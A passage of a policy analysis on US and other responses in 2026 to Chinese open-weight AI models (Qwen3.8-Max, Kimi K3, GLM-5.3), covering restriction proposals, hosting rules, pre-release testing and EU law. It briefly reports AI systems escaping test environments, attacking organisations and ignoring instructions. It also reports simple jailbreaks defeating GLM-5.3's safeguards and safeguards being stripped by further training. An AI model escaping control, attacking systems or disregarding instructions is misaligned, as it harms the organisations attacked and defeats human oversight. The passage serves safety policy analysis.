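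The exclusion of open models drew criticism for different reasons. Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the exclusion exempts the releases that worry Washington most, those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption might help Chinese developers. Some companies that work with open weights feared instead that customers would come to prefer closed models that had passed a government review.

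On 4 August, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. An extension would affect American developers of open models, including Nvidia, but would do little about Alibaba as long as the reviews stayed voluntary.

### The administration steps back

The officials involved never agreed. WIRED describes Bessent as perhaps the most aggressive of them towards Chinese AI, and reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took a hard line. Lutnick was nearer the middle. On 23 July, when CAISI and UK AISI published their test of K3, he played down the model and wrote that it had done worse than leading American models on key benchmarks. Sacks agreed and called for an end to the "Kimi Panic". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, usually had the final word and examined proposals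 from all sides before they reached Trump.

After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration dropped the idea of harsh restrictions for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times. Even the hawks could support this. Bessent had told Wiles that the United States and its allies needed to develop their own open-weight models faster, and Lutnick had looked for ways to encourage American companies to do so.

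The US government had other reasons to wait besides companies' lobbying. Xi Jinping, China's leader, was due to visit the White House in September, and people in the industry expected no hard measures before then. The test of K3 had also given officials grounds to say that American models were still well ahead. It is unclear from the reporting which reason mattered most, but fear of friction with Beijing had been enough to protect DeepSeek in June, before the companies organised. The threat of sanctions remained, and the government took narrower measures from September.

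The release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights did not reopen the question. No US official appears to have responded publicly to the model by name. Hoefer's remark about "Qwen" is the closest example, but he is a lobbyist and spoke before the weights came out. Cotton's letter, also written before the release, mentions Qwen only as the model behind an Airbnb chatbot.

The clearest example is a letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Khanna (2026) wrote it on 13 August, the day after Alibaba published the weights, and asked how the Commerce Department would deal with the risks of Chinese open-weight models. He discussed K3 at length, including a report that it had escaped from a test environment in August, but did not mention Alibaba or Qwen.

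Khanna also asked about reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models. The centre had lost its director, Chris Fall, in July and had only an acting head. The reported block or the lack of a permanent director might help explain why it published no test of Qwen3.8-Max, although it still published one of GLM-5.3.

Officials may have thought that Alibaba's model added little risk, since the similar K3 had already been available for download for about two weeks.

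## August 2026: what commentators proposed and what can still be controlled

Analysts outside government wrote a great deal that summer about what to do about Chinese open-weight models, but most had Kimi K3 in mind and few said much about Qwen3.8-Max. The two most detailed policy proposals, both published in August by the online journal Just Security, do not mention Alibaba, although most of their recommendations would also apply to its model.

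### What commentators said about Qwen3.8-Max

Most commentary that names the model dates from the days after Alibaba previewed it on 19 July, before anyone could download it. Much of it is about why Alibaba decided to publish the weights. Ben Thompson, who writes a widely read technology newsletter, suspected in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the reason was a speech that week in which Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its risks, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Beijing had not pushed Alibaba directly. He thought Alibaba's closed models had not been good enough to win paying customers, "so Alibaba folded". Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November, which fits Mowshowitz's explanation better, unless new Chinese export rules forced the change.

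The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that Qwen3.8-Max would make as much of an impression as K3 or GLM-5.2. In *Open models recap*, a podcast with Florian Brand, he said that Alibaba's largest models had never ranked as highly as its small ones. Mowshowitz thought Qwen3.8-Max might well turn out better than K3. Lambert's prediction was closer, since K3 stayed slightly ahead on the Artificial Analysis index.

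After the launch, Latent Space (2026) welcomed "a very nice win for open weights". *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* was less positive because the download lacks some of the hosted model's features. It predicted that most developers would benefit indirectly, as hosting companies competed on price and others distilled smaller models from Qwen3.8-Max. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* mentions "a new model from Qwen" only as one of several very large Chinese releases. None of these commentators examined what an attacker could do with Qwen3.8-Max.

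### Test first, then restrict

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the most detailed case for restrictions in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security on 17 August, five days after Alibaba released the weights. The piece appears to be by Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser who wrote about the same risks in June in *Red Lines* (2026).

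Remler accepts that running a Chinese model on American hardware keeps the user's data out of China. But the user still gets whatever is in the weights, including the Communist Party's positions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The model may also write worse code. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics that Beijing considers sensitive. Remler also doubts that the government can keep sensitive uses separate from ordinary ones, because a defence contractor may end up with code written for a startup.

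He nevertheless opposes an immediate ban. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He proposes that CAISI first test Chinese models quickly and publish the results. According to Remler, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department's leaders then left the results unpublished for months. He thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

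NIST would then write voluntary standards on measurable weaknesses, including jailbreaks, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Such standards can later become binding, as NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information did for defence contractors.

Finally, the Commerce Department would use its powers over technology supply chains to stop American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or passing requests to Chinese services. Remler gives two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category, internet-connected car technology from China or Russia. A similar category-wide rule could name the models, developers and uses it covered, based on the test results.

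This order has an advantage over the options officials discussed in July, because companies and courts could check the evidence before a restriction took effect. But Remler seems to have already decided the outcome, writing that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing. Some of his evidence is also old. R1 came out in January 2025, and when CAISI tried publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in July 2026, none worked. Officials would need to test Qwen3.8-Max itself to know whether it is more like R1 or GLM-5.2.

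The Kaspersky precedent also applies less well to downloaded weights than to the version hosted on Alibaba's cloud. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and keeps receiving updates from its maker. A downloaded copy of Alibaba's model has no such access unless the user grants it, and Alibaba cannot change the copy.

Remler identifies a problem that Alibaba's licence shares with Moonshot's. A company that sells access to K3 and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, on terms its customers might never see. Alibaba requires a similar agreement above $50 million.

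### The same test for every model

Just Security published *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* on 3 August, the day Alibaba launched its model. The article argues that the most important dangers are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that none of them depends on a developer's nationality. Its main examples involve American companies. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic then reported that its own models had escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations.

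Under this proposal, every sufficiently capable model would have to pass tests for these dangers before entering the US market and keep passing them afterwards. Chinese models that passed would be admitted on the same terms as American ones. The author argues that China could hardly call this unfair, because it already makes foreign developers submit their models to its internet regulator for checks against its censorship rules. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* had made a similar case in July, warning that a global boycott of Chinese models would be hard to arrange and even harder to enforce.

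The proposal works well for closed models. With open weights, it has the same problem as Amodei's call for mandatory testing, because a model may lose its safeguards after it has passed. The proposal calls for withdrawing a model from the market if later tests reveal a flaw, but a government can only make sellers withdraw it. If Alibaba had refused to take part, American hosting companies would have had to drop Qwen3.8-Max, but everyone with a copy could have kept using it.

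On distillation, the author wants companies to stop relying on national security law and take their complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can bar imports that infringe intellectual property. That probably would not work against a download, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power over imported articles does not extend to data sent electronically.

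### Leave open models alone and compete

Thompson thinks Americans have exaggerated the economic threat from Chinese models. Open weights save a company the cost of developing a model, but the company still has to pay to run it. K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but reportedly used many more tokens to do the same work. If several models can do a job equally well, the seller with the lowest running costs makes the most money. Thompson expects that to be OpenAI or Anthropic, because they reach each level of ability months earlier and so have more time to reduce the cost of running models at that level.

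The test results for Qwen3.8-Max give this argument some support. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts its cost at $1.13 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Opus 4.8 scored one point lower and cost $2.03. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 matched Opus's score and cost $0.40, so an American company could already undercut Alibaba at roughly the same level of ability.

Thompson worries about cyberattacks and dependence on China. He wants Congress to protect the collection of training data as fair use and to ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. American developers of open-weight models mostly obey those terms, so they learn from Claude second-hand by distilling Chinese models. He would also relax the limits on using Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol for security work, so that companies under attack don't have to do what Hugging Face did and turn to a Chinese model. Willison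 (2026) liked the distillation proposal partly because AI companies that trained on unlicensed data now object when others train on their models' output.

Lambert's security argument against a ban, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, is that attackers around the world would keep using the best Chinese models while law-abiding American defenders could not. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, which he sees as a useful buffer. He wants the government to build up its model-testing capacity with the urgency of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines.

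A buffer helps only if defenders use it, and it doesn't settle what to do when an open-weight model becomes truly dangerous. Before K3's weights came out, Mowshowitz estimated about a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. He opposed banning Chinese models but expected an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview by the end of the year unless Beijing intervened. By October, no open-weight model had matched it on Epoch AI's hacking index.

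Lambert thinks that publishing the weights of Mythos itself would have done relatively little harm in July 2026, but he writes that an open-weight model with no rival at the frontier would pose serious risks. Neither he nor Mowshowitz expects open weights to stay harmless, and they disagree mainly about how soon the danger will come. A policy of leaving open weights unrestricted therefore needs some way of deciding when to end it.

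### Open models as a bid for influence

Other analysts worried less about misuse than about what China gains when the rest of the world builds on its models. The British foreign policy institute Chatham House published *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) the day after Alibaba released the weights. The article argues that Beijing's attempts to shape global AI rules would get little attention without good models. In July China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members from what the institute counts as the Global South. The article cites almost a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models as part of the international reach that it says helps China lead the drafting of rules.

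The institute is probably right that good models make China a more attractive partner, but it gives no example of a country that joined WAICO because of them. Downloads are also a poor measure of influence, because one developer can download a model many times and then abandon it. Few ministries could run Qwen3.8-Max themselves, so Alibaba's smaller models seem more likely to spread the way the institute describes.

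Ngor Luong had offered an economic version of the argument in March in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a research paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes two cycles that feed each other. In the digital cycle, cheap open models attract developers, who improve them and attract more users. By March, people had published more than 100,000 Qwen-derived models on Hugging Face. In the physical cycle, Chinese factories and robots use the models and produce industrial data that helps train better ones. American controls on advanced chips slow the digital cycle but, according to Luong, are poorly suited to the physical one.

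Alibaba receives no data from a copy of Qwen that a German factory runs on its own servers, and it learns from the factory's changes only if the factory publishes them. The physical cycle is therefore more plausible inside China, where Alibaba can work directly with manufacturers. Restricting Americans' use of Qwen would do little to interrupt it.

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma compares open weights to the cheap network equipment that Huawei sold to poorer countries. The United States let Huawei's equipment into rural networks and later found that removing it would cost almost $5 billion. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Qwen as a way to draw customers to Alibaba Cloud. In Sharma's view, countries become dependent because they will need the next release, whatever they can do with the weights they already have.

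For example, anyone who had built on Qwen3.8-Max in August and wanted the best Qwen model in November had to use Alibaba's servers or switch to another developer. Switching was possible because Moonshot and Z.ai also published weights. Sharma accepts that the dependence is shallow as long as a ministry can retrain on an American model within a few months. But the closest substitutes were also Chinese, so a user might be fairly independent of Alibaba but still depend on China. Sharma wants the United States to offer its own open models, with affordable computing and financing. That would cost far more than a restriction and would not stop criminals from using Qwen.

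### Rules for cloud hosts

Each of these proposals works only if a government can still give orders to someone after a developer publishes the weights. For a very large model, the obvious candidates are the companies that run it for others.

The share of users that a rule on hosts reaches is roughly

share reached = share of users who rely on a host × share of those hosts that must obey the rule.

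Suppose that 95% of the people using the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max rely on a hosting company because they do not own a server with eight or more advanced chips, and that 80% of them use American hosts. An American rule on hosting companies would then reach 76% of users. Qwen3.8-27B runs on a laptop, so perhaps only 10% of its users need a host. If 80% of those also use American hosts, the same rule would reach 8% of users. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would show a large gap between the two models.

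Even the 76% is an upper limit on how many people would stop using the model, because some would move to a foreign host, and attackers have the strongest reason to do so. The rule would work best on law-abiding companies that want a reliable supplier.

Much of the rule's effect also depends on what counts as hosting. A company that sells answers from Qwen3.8-Max can stop offering the model, but one that rents out empty servers may not know what its customers load onto them and would have to inspect their work to find out. If the rule covered only the first kind of company, a capable user could still rent a server and install the weights there.

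Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, warned against scaring big cloud companies away from Chinese models altogether, because startups would turn to "sketchier providers". Mowshowitz, who quotes the comment in full, raised the same objection to making hosts liable for security breaches. Governments might achieve more by asking hosts to check their customers and report signs of abuse than by making them drop the model.

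### Government purchasing and regulated industries

A government has the clearest authority over what it buys. Sharma notes that by early September every restriction on Chinese models that Congress had enacted worked through government purchasing, including a December 2025 order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Purchasing rules apply to federal agencies and, if officials write them broadly enough, to contractors. They are fairly easy to enforce because a contractor that breaks them can lose its contract.

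They don't cover private companies that sell nothing to the government, and may also miss models hidden inside other products. Remler writes that the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf have both built in models from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. A contractor could therefore use a Chinese model without having chosen one. Altered copies of Qwen3.8-Max under other names would be even harder to detect.

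Banks, power companies and other regulated businesses usually follow their supervisors' advice even when it isn't binding. Ball predicted that the administration would use this to discourage Chinese models without banning them. For example, a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors in the models might be enough to make banks avoid them. Such warnings are quick and easy to issue, and they reach the companies where a faulty model could do the most damage, but they have little effect on startups and none on criminals.

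Ball added that the warnings would not need to be especially well justified, but Remler fears that weak justification would make restrictions look arbitrary. A vague warning could also leave a bank worse prepared for an attack. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, considers this a good reason not to ban foreign open-weight models, although he expects someone to strip the safeguards from each new one. A regulator could reduce the harm by letting banks run approved models on isolated machines during an emergency.

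### Repositories and apps

Governments could also order Hugging Face to remove a model's files. This would affect casual users and companies whose software downloads models automatically, but not people willing to look elsewhere. Alibaba also posted Qwen3.8-Max on ModelScope, its own Chinese repository, where an American order would not apply.

File size would hardly slow anyone down. At one gigabit per second, the 1,450-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8-Max downloads in a little over three hours, and the 13.5-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8-27B downloads in less than two minutes. A repository would also have to find and remove all the altered copies.

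An American order might not survive in court either. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may be unlawful. App stores are an easier target, but removing a Chinese developer's app only blocks an easy way to reach that developer's servers. That could keep some users' data out of China without affecting the weights.

### Chips and access to closed models

Controls on chips and on distillation can't affect a model that is already public, but they might delay its successor. Remler calls this going on offense, and wants tighter export controls and sanctions on companies that distil American models without permission.

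Chip controls affect developers such as Alibaba when they train new models and when they serve customers from their own clouds. By Luong's figures, Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took about 33 times as much computing to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from the same year. But Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese developers gained a lot of computing capacity in late 2025 and early 2026 through smuggling and data centres abroad. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, which Brand thinks is very likely true.

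A commentary in Lawfare points out that three years of chip controls did not open a lasting gap, and names Qwen among the models now at or near the frontier. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed faster without them. But American export controls may also have helped bring about the releases that now worry Washington. Ball thinks the Chinese government allows such capable models to be open partly because the country lacks the computing power to serve many customers.

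Closing suspected distillers' accounts affects companies that need new answers from the newest closed models, but it can't take back the answers they already have. How much it would slow them depends on what they use the answers for. Thompson argues that distillation has become more valuable as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. Lambert strongly disagrees, because a large training run of this kind involves tens of millions of attempts, and using Fable or GPT-5.6 to grade them would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. He thinks a stronger model's answers help mostly at an earlier stage, when a developer trains its model to imitate good examples.

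Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba fits that earlier stage. If the 28.8 million alleged exchanges came from long tasks of 64 exchanges each, the average number of steps Qwen3.8-Max took on one Artificial Analysis test, they would make up about 450,000 tasks. That is far too few to grade a large reinforcement learning run, but nearly half the million examples that Lambert says could once have brought a model very close to the frontier. He thinks such examples matter less now.

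Blocking access might therefore slow Alibaba's progress in areas where Claude is especially good, such as programming, but not stop it. Alibaba could also learn from other companies' open-weight models, which it can run without an account that the developer could close.

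## August and September 2026: safety checks before weights are released

Governments have little control over a model once its weights are public, so the most important safety checks are those a developer makes before releasing them. The Chinese developer Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August 2026 with no safety results on the model card. Two days later Z.ai, also Chinese, launched GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model had become very good at hacking.

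### What Alibaba disclosed

None of the 31 benchmarks on Alibaba's model card measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how well it can attack a computer system, or how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The card refers readers to a launch post for more detail, and Alibaba may have published safety results elsewhere or kept them private. The card therefore doesn't prove that Alibaba skipped safety testing, but a hospital or hosting company can't use it to assess these risks.

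Alibaba also waited nine days after launching the hosted model to publish the weights, apparently without making the release depend on any test. Z.ai waited only five days longer, but gave a safety reason for the delay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly done this before.

### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

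Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. In part of that training, the model practised hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in The Batch, explains that the company had rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and that the model also became much better at exploiting them.

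The scores below come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
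| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai's card labels the Anthropic scores as Fable 5's, but The Batch and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attribute them to Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5. The scores on the two attack benchmarks seem more likely to be from Mythos 5, because Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 block advanced hacking requests.

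GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little because it leads Mythos 5 by only about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 only once on each task. The more important change is on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score in two months and closed over half of the gap to Mythos 5.

The card also contains some of the only published hacking scores for Qwen3.8-Max. The model scored 78.5% on CyberGym, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On ExploitGym it appears to have solved only 26 tasks in six hours, fewer than GLM-5.2. Z.ai ran this test on its competitor's model itself and adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain. But if it is roughly right, Alibaba's release added little to what attackers could already do with Kimi K3. There is no similar comparison for biology.

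Z.ai planned to give selected security partners access first, in controlled settings, and to widen access later. According to eWeek, Z.ai also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate defensive testing. Baptista and Chen report that the most sensitive hacking functions would be open only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. They compare the plan to Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Mythos models.

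Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that these controls would not apply to downloaded copies. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

While Z.ai was still holding back GLM-5.3, it published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. The Batch gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is hard to tell how much its release undermined the delay as a precaution.

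### What outsiders found after the release

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. They also tested the model's safeguards themselves and found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

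The comparison probably favours Claude, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, chose the attacks and knows its own defences well. But the result for GLM-5.3 is consistent with CAISI's finding in July that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that required it to build an attack. It also suggests that two weeks of extra safety work did not produce safeguards that could stop even an unsophisticated attacker. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can use the model too.

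The security company Irregular later ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry defenders who want to run it on their own networks. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment that put GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

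These results broadly support the hacking scores that Z.ai published at launch, so Z.ai was fairly open about how dangerous the model might be. It was less open about its safeguards, since its model card, like Alibaba's, does not give refusal rates for dangerous requests.

### What a two-week delay can achieve

The delay was most useful to Z.ai. It gave the company time to test the model and a last chance to keep the weights private. But Z.ai had already announced an approximate release date, so withholding the weights would have meant breaking a public promise.

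The selected partners also benefited. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the organisations that helped Z.ai test the model, all of them Chinese, including Tsinghua University, Nankai University, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin. On launch day Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws found in 269 software projects, including parts of the Linux operating system that much of the world depends on. Western companies and users benefit from such work if the finders report the flaws and somebody fixes them. But most of this search must have taken place before the two weeks began, so it supports testing with partners more than it supports the delay.

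Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. That could help volunteers who maintain widely used software without a security team, but two weeks is very little time to repair what a scan finds. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and users such as hospitals and small businesses then have to install the update.

Defenders had already had a much longer warning from closed models, which Barry estimated at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Z.ai's fourteen-day delay is only about 7% of that, so it could add a little to this head start but hardly replace it. Project Glasswing, under which defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, started about five months before Fasano and colleagues wrote about GLM-5.3.

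A longer delay would help defenders more, but Z.ai would be more likely to lose users to developers that don't wait. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all releasing strong models that summer. If one of them published an equally capable model during the delay, the delay would stop protecting anyone. Even without that, a delay only postpones the risk from open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

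### Testing the model that an attacker would use

Safety researchers mostly want developers to change what they do before a release. Their most basic proposal is to test a modified version of the model as well as the original. Tse and colleagues want testers to estimate the worst case by modifying the model as a capable attacker would and then measuring what it can do.

OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological laboratory work requires. Other leading open-weight models of the time did about as well, which limited the extra risk from the release. OpenAI published the weights even though its researchers concluded that gpt-oss could still add new biological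 capabilities.

GLM-5.3 shows why such tests matter. In July, CAISI and UK AISI accurately measured GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it, but within weeks Z.ai had trained the same base model to more than double its ExploitBench score. Z.ai has expertise and computing power that most attackers lack, but GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded organisation could have tried something similar.

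A developer that spends a week modifying its model for such a test may miss what an intelligence agency could do in six months. Developers also have a commercial reason not to test too thoroughly, which is an argument for giving outside testers full access to the weights before release. Tse and colleagues recommend such access, and want developers to repeat the tests after any important change to a model's training or tools. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. If that holds at 2.4 trillion parameters, tests of the unmodified Qwen3.8-Max could be especially misleading.

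### Safeguards that might survive publication

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data, for example by removing documents about how to make pathogens more dangerous. An attacker cannot reactivate a skill that the model never learned. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted later attempts to add the knowledge much better than models that developers had tried to fix after training.

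Casper and colleagues are a little more cautious. Several research teams have used filtering to reduce what models know about biological risks, in one case with less than 1% of the computing used for training. But that filter also removed many harmless documents, and filtering did not work when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. It seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science, and it has little effect on simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A model may also get dangerous information from the internet or a document its user supplies.

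Filtering is least promising for hacking, the skill that worried Z.ai. Fixing software flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them, and Casper and colleagues list separating the two as an open problem. A developer that filtered out everything about software flaws would probably get a model that is worse at programming. Z.ai instead trained its model to find these flaws.

Tamper resistance aims to make safeguards harder to remove. Ideally, removing them would take almost as much work as training a new model. Nobody has achieved this reliably. According to Tse and colleagues, other researchers have defeated some leading methods with very little additional training, and some evaluations made safeguards look more durable than they were. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of training.

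Everyone can use a single modified copy once it is published, so tampering has to be difficult or expensive enough to deter the most capable group willing to publish one. This is much harder than deterring an average criminal.

Some researchers hope to train a model in separate parts, so that a developer could publish most of it and withhold the part with dangerous capabilities. Others want to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with an authorised key. Neither method was a realistic option for Alibaba in August 2026. Tse and colleagues report that training in separate parts has worked only at small scale and that nobody has demonstrated the encryption method on a frontier model.

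### Deciding who the attacker is

A test result means little without some idea of who might misuse the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that before testing, developers describe the attackers they have in mind, just as medical researchers register a trial's plan before seeing its results. The description would cover the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

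For Qwen3.8-Max, an attacker's infrastructure and money would make the biggest difference because of the hardware the model needs. A developer that tests only what a novice could do might conclude that the model is safe and overlook the danger from a criminal group that can rent a server. Writing down the attacker profile before testing lets others see which attackers the developer chose to consider, and makes it harder for the developer to change that choice after seeing the scores.

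The profiles have a weakness when applied to open weights, because attackers can help one another. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. A separate profile for each group would be misleading unless it included tools that the other groups might publish.

Even with profiles, tests cannot prove that a system is safe. The taxonomy paper quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

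### Thresholds for release

The framework by Tse and colleagues, which came out in November, tries to turn the evidence into a decision. It sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving the weights only to approved researchers or by offering the model only through its own servers.
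- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification and how well society could withstand the harm. Because nobody can monitor copies of an open-weight model, it should enter a higher zone at a lower level of ability than a closed model would. The zone also depends on how prepared defenders are, so a model that is too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable the next.

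The framework is sensible, but it leaves the developer a lot of discretion. It calls for a "holistic judgment" and gives no formula for combining the four considerations, so two developers could place the same model in different zones while both following it.

Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged approach. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai. They write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they do not report what those evaluations found. They also write that many of the controls suited to the yellow zone stop working once the weights are public. A staged release that ends in full publication therefore makes sense only if the tests show that the model belongs in the green zone even with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's results suggest that an attacker hardly needed to remove GLM-5.3's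 safeguards, so only the model's limited abilities or society's defences could justify publishing it.

Qwen3.8-Max might have passed more easily on hacking, because it seems to be weaker than models that were already public. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with existing models. For other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, Alibaba's model card lacks the information needed to place the model in any zone.

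### What European law required

The European Union has binding rules for such releases. Its AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the European market, which, under the European Commission's guidelines, includes uploading one to a public repository. The law imposes extra duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

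Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing Qwen3.8-Max took, but a common rule of thumb gives an estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

The model uses 95 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba said it trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. If Qwen3.8-Max used as many, its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold.

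The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act exempts some open-source developers from part of the paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk. So if the estimate is right, Alibaba had to test the model's safety before releasing it, although the law does not require it to publish the results on a model card.

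These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers was due to follow on 2 August 2026, the day before Alibaba launched the model. It is unclear whether enforcement began on schedule or whether any European authority responded to Qwen3.8-Max. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Alibaba was not on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, and it is unclear whether it has signed since. Companies that do not sign must meet the same duties and show by other means that they comply.

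The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though this would do little about copies people already hold. Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become legally responsible for it as a provider, as Tse and colleagues note, but the Commission's guidelines suggest setting the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that, so a person who did so and published the result would probably fall below the threshold.

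### Chinese rules and voluntary frameworks

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public inside the country, with much emphasis on political content. They are relevant to Alibaba's own chatbot but were not designed to stop foreigners from misusing downloaded weights. In August 2026 the Chinese government was also considering export limits, which could affect published weights more directly.

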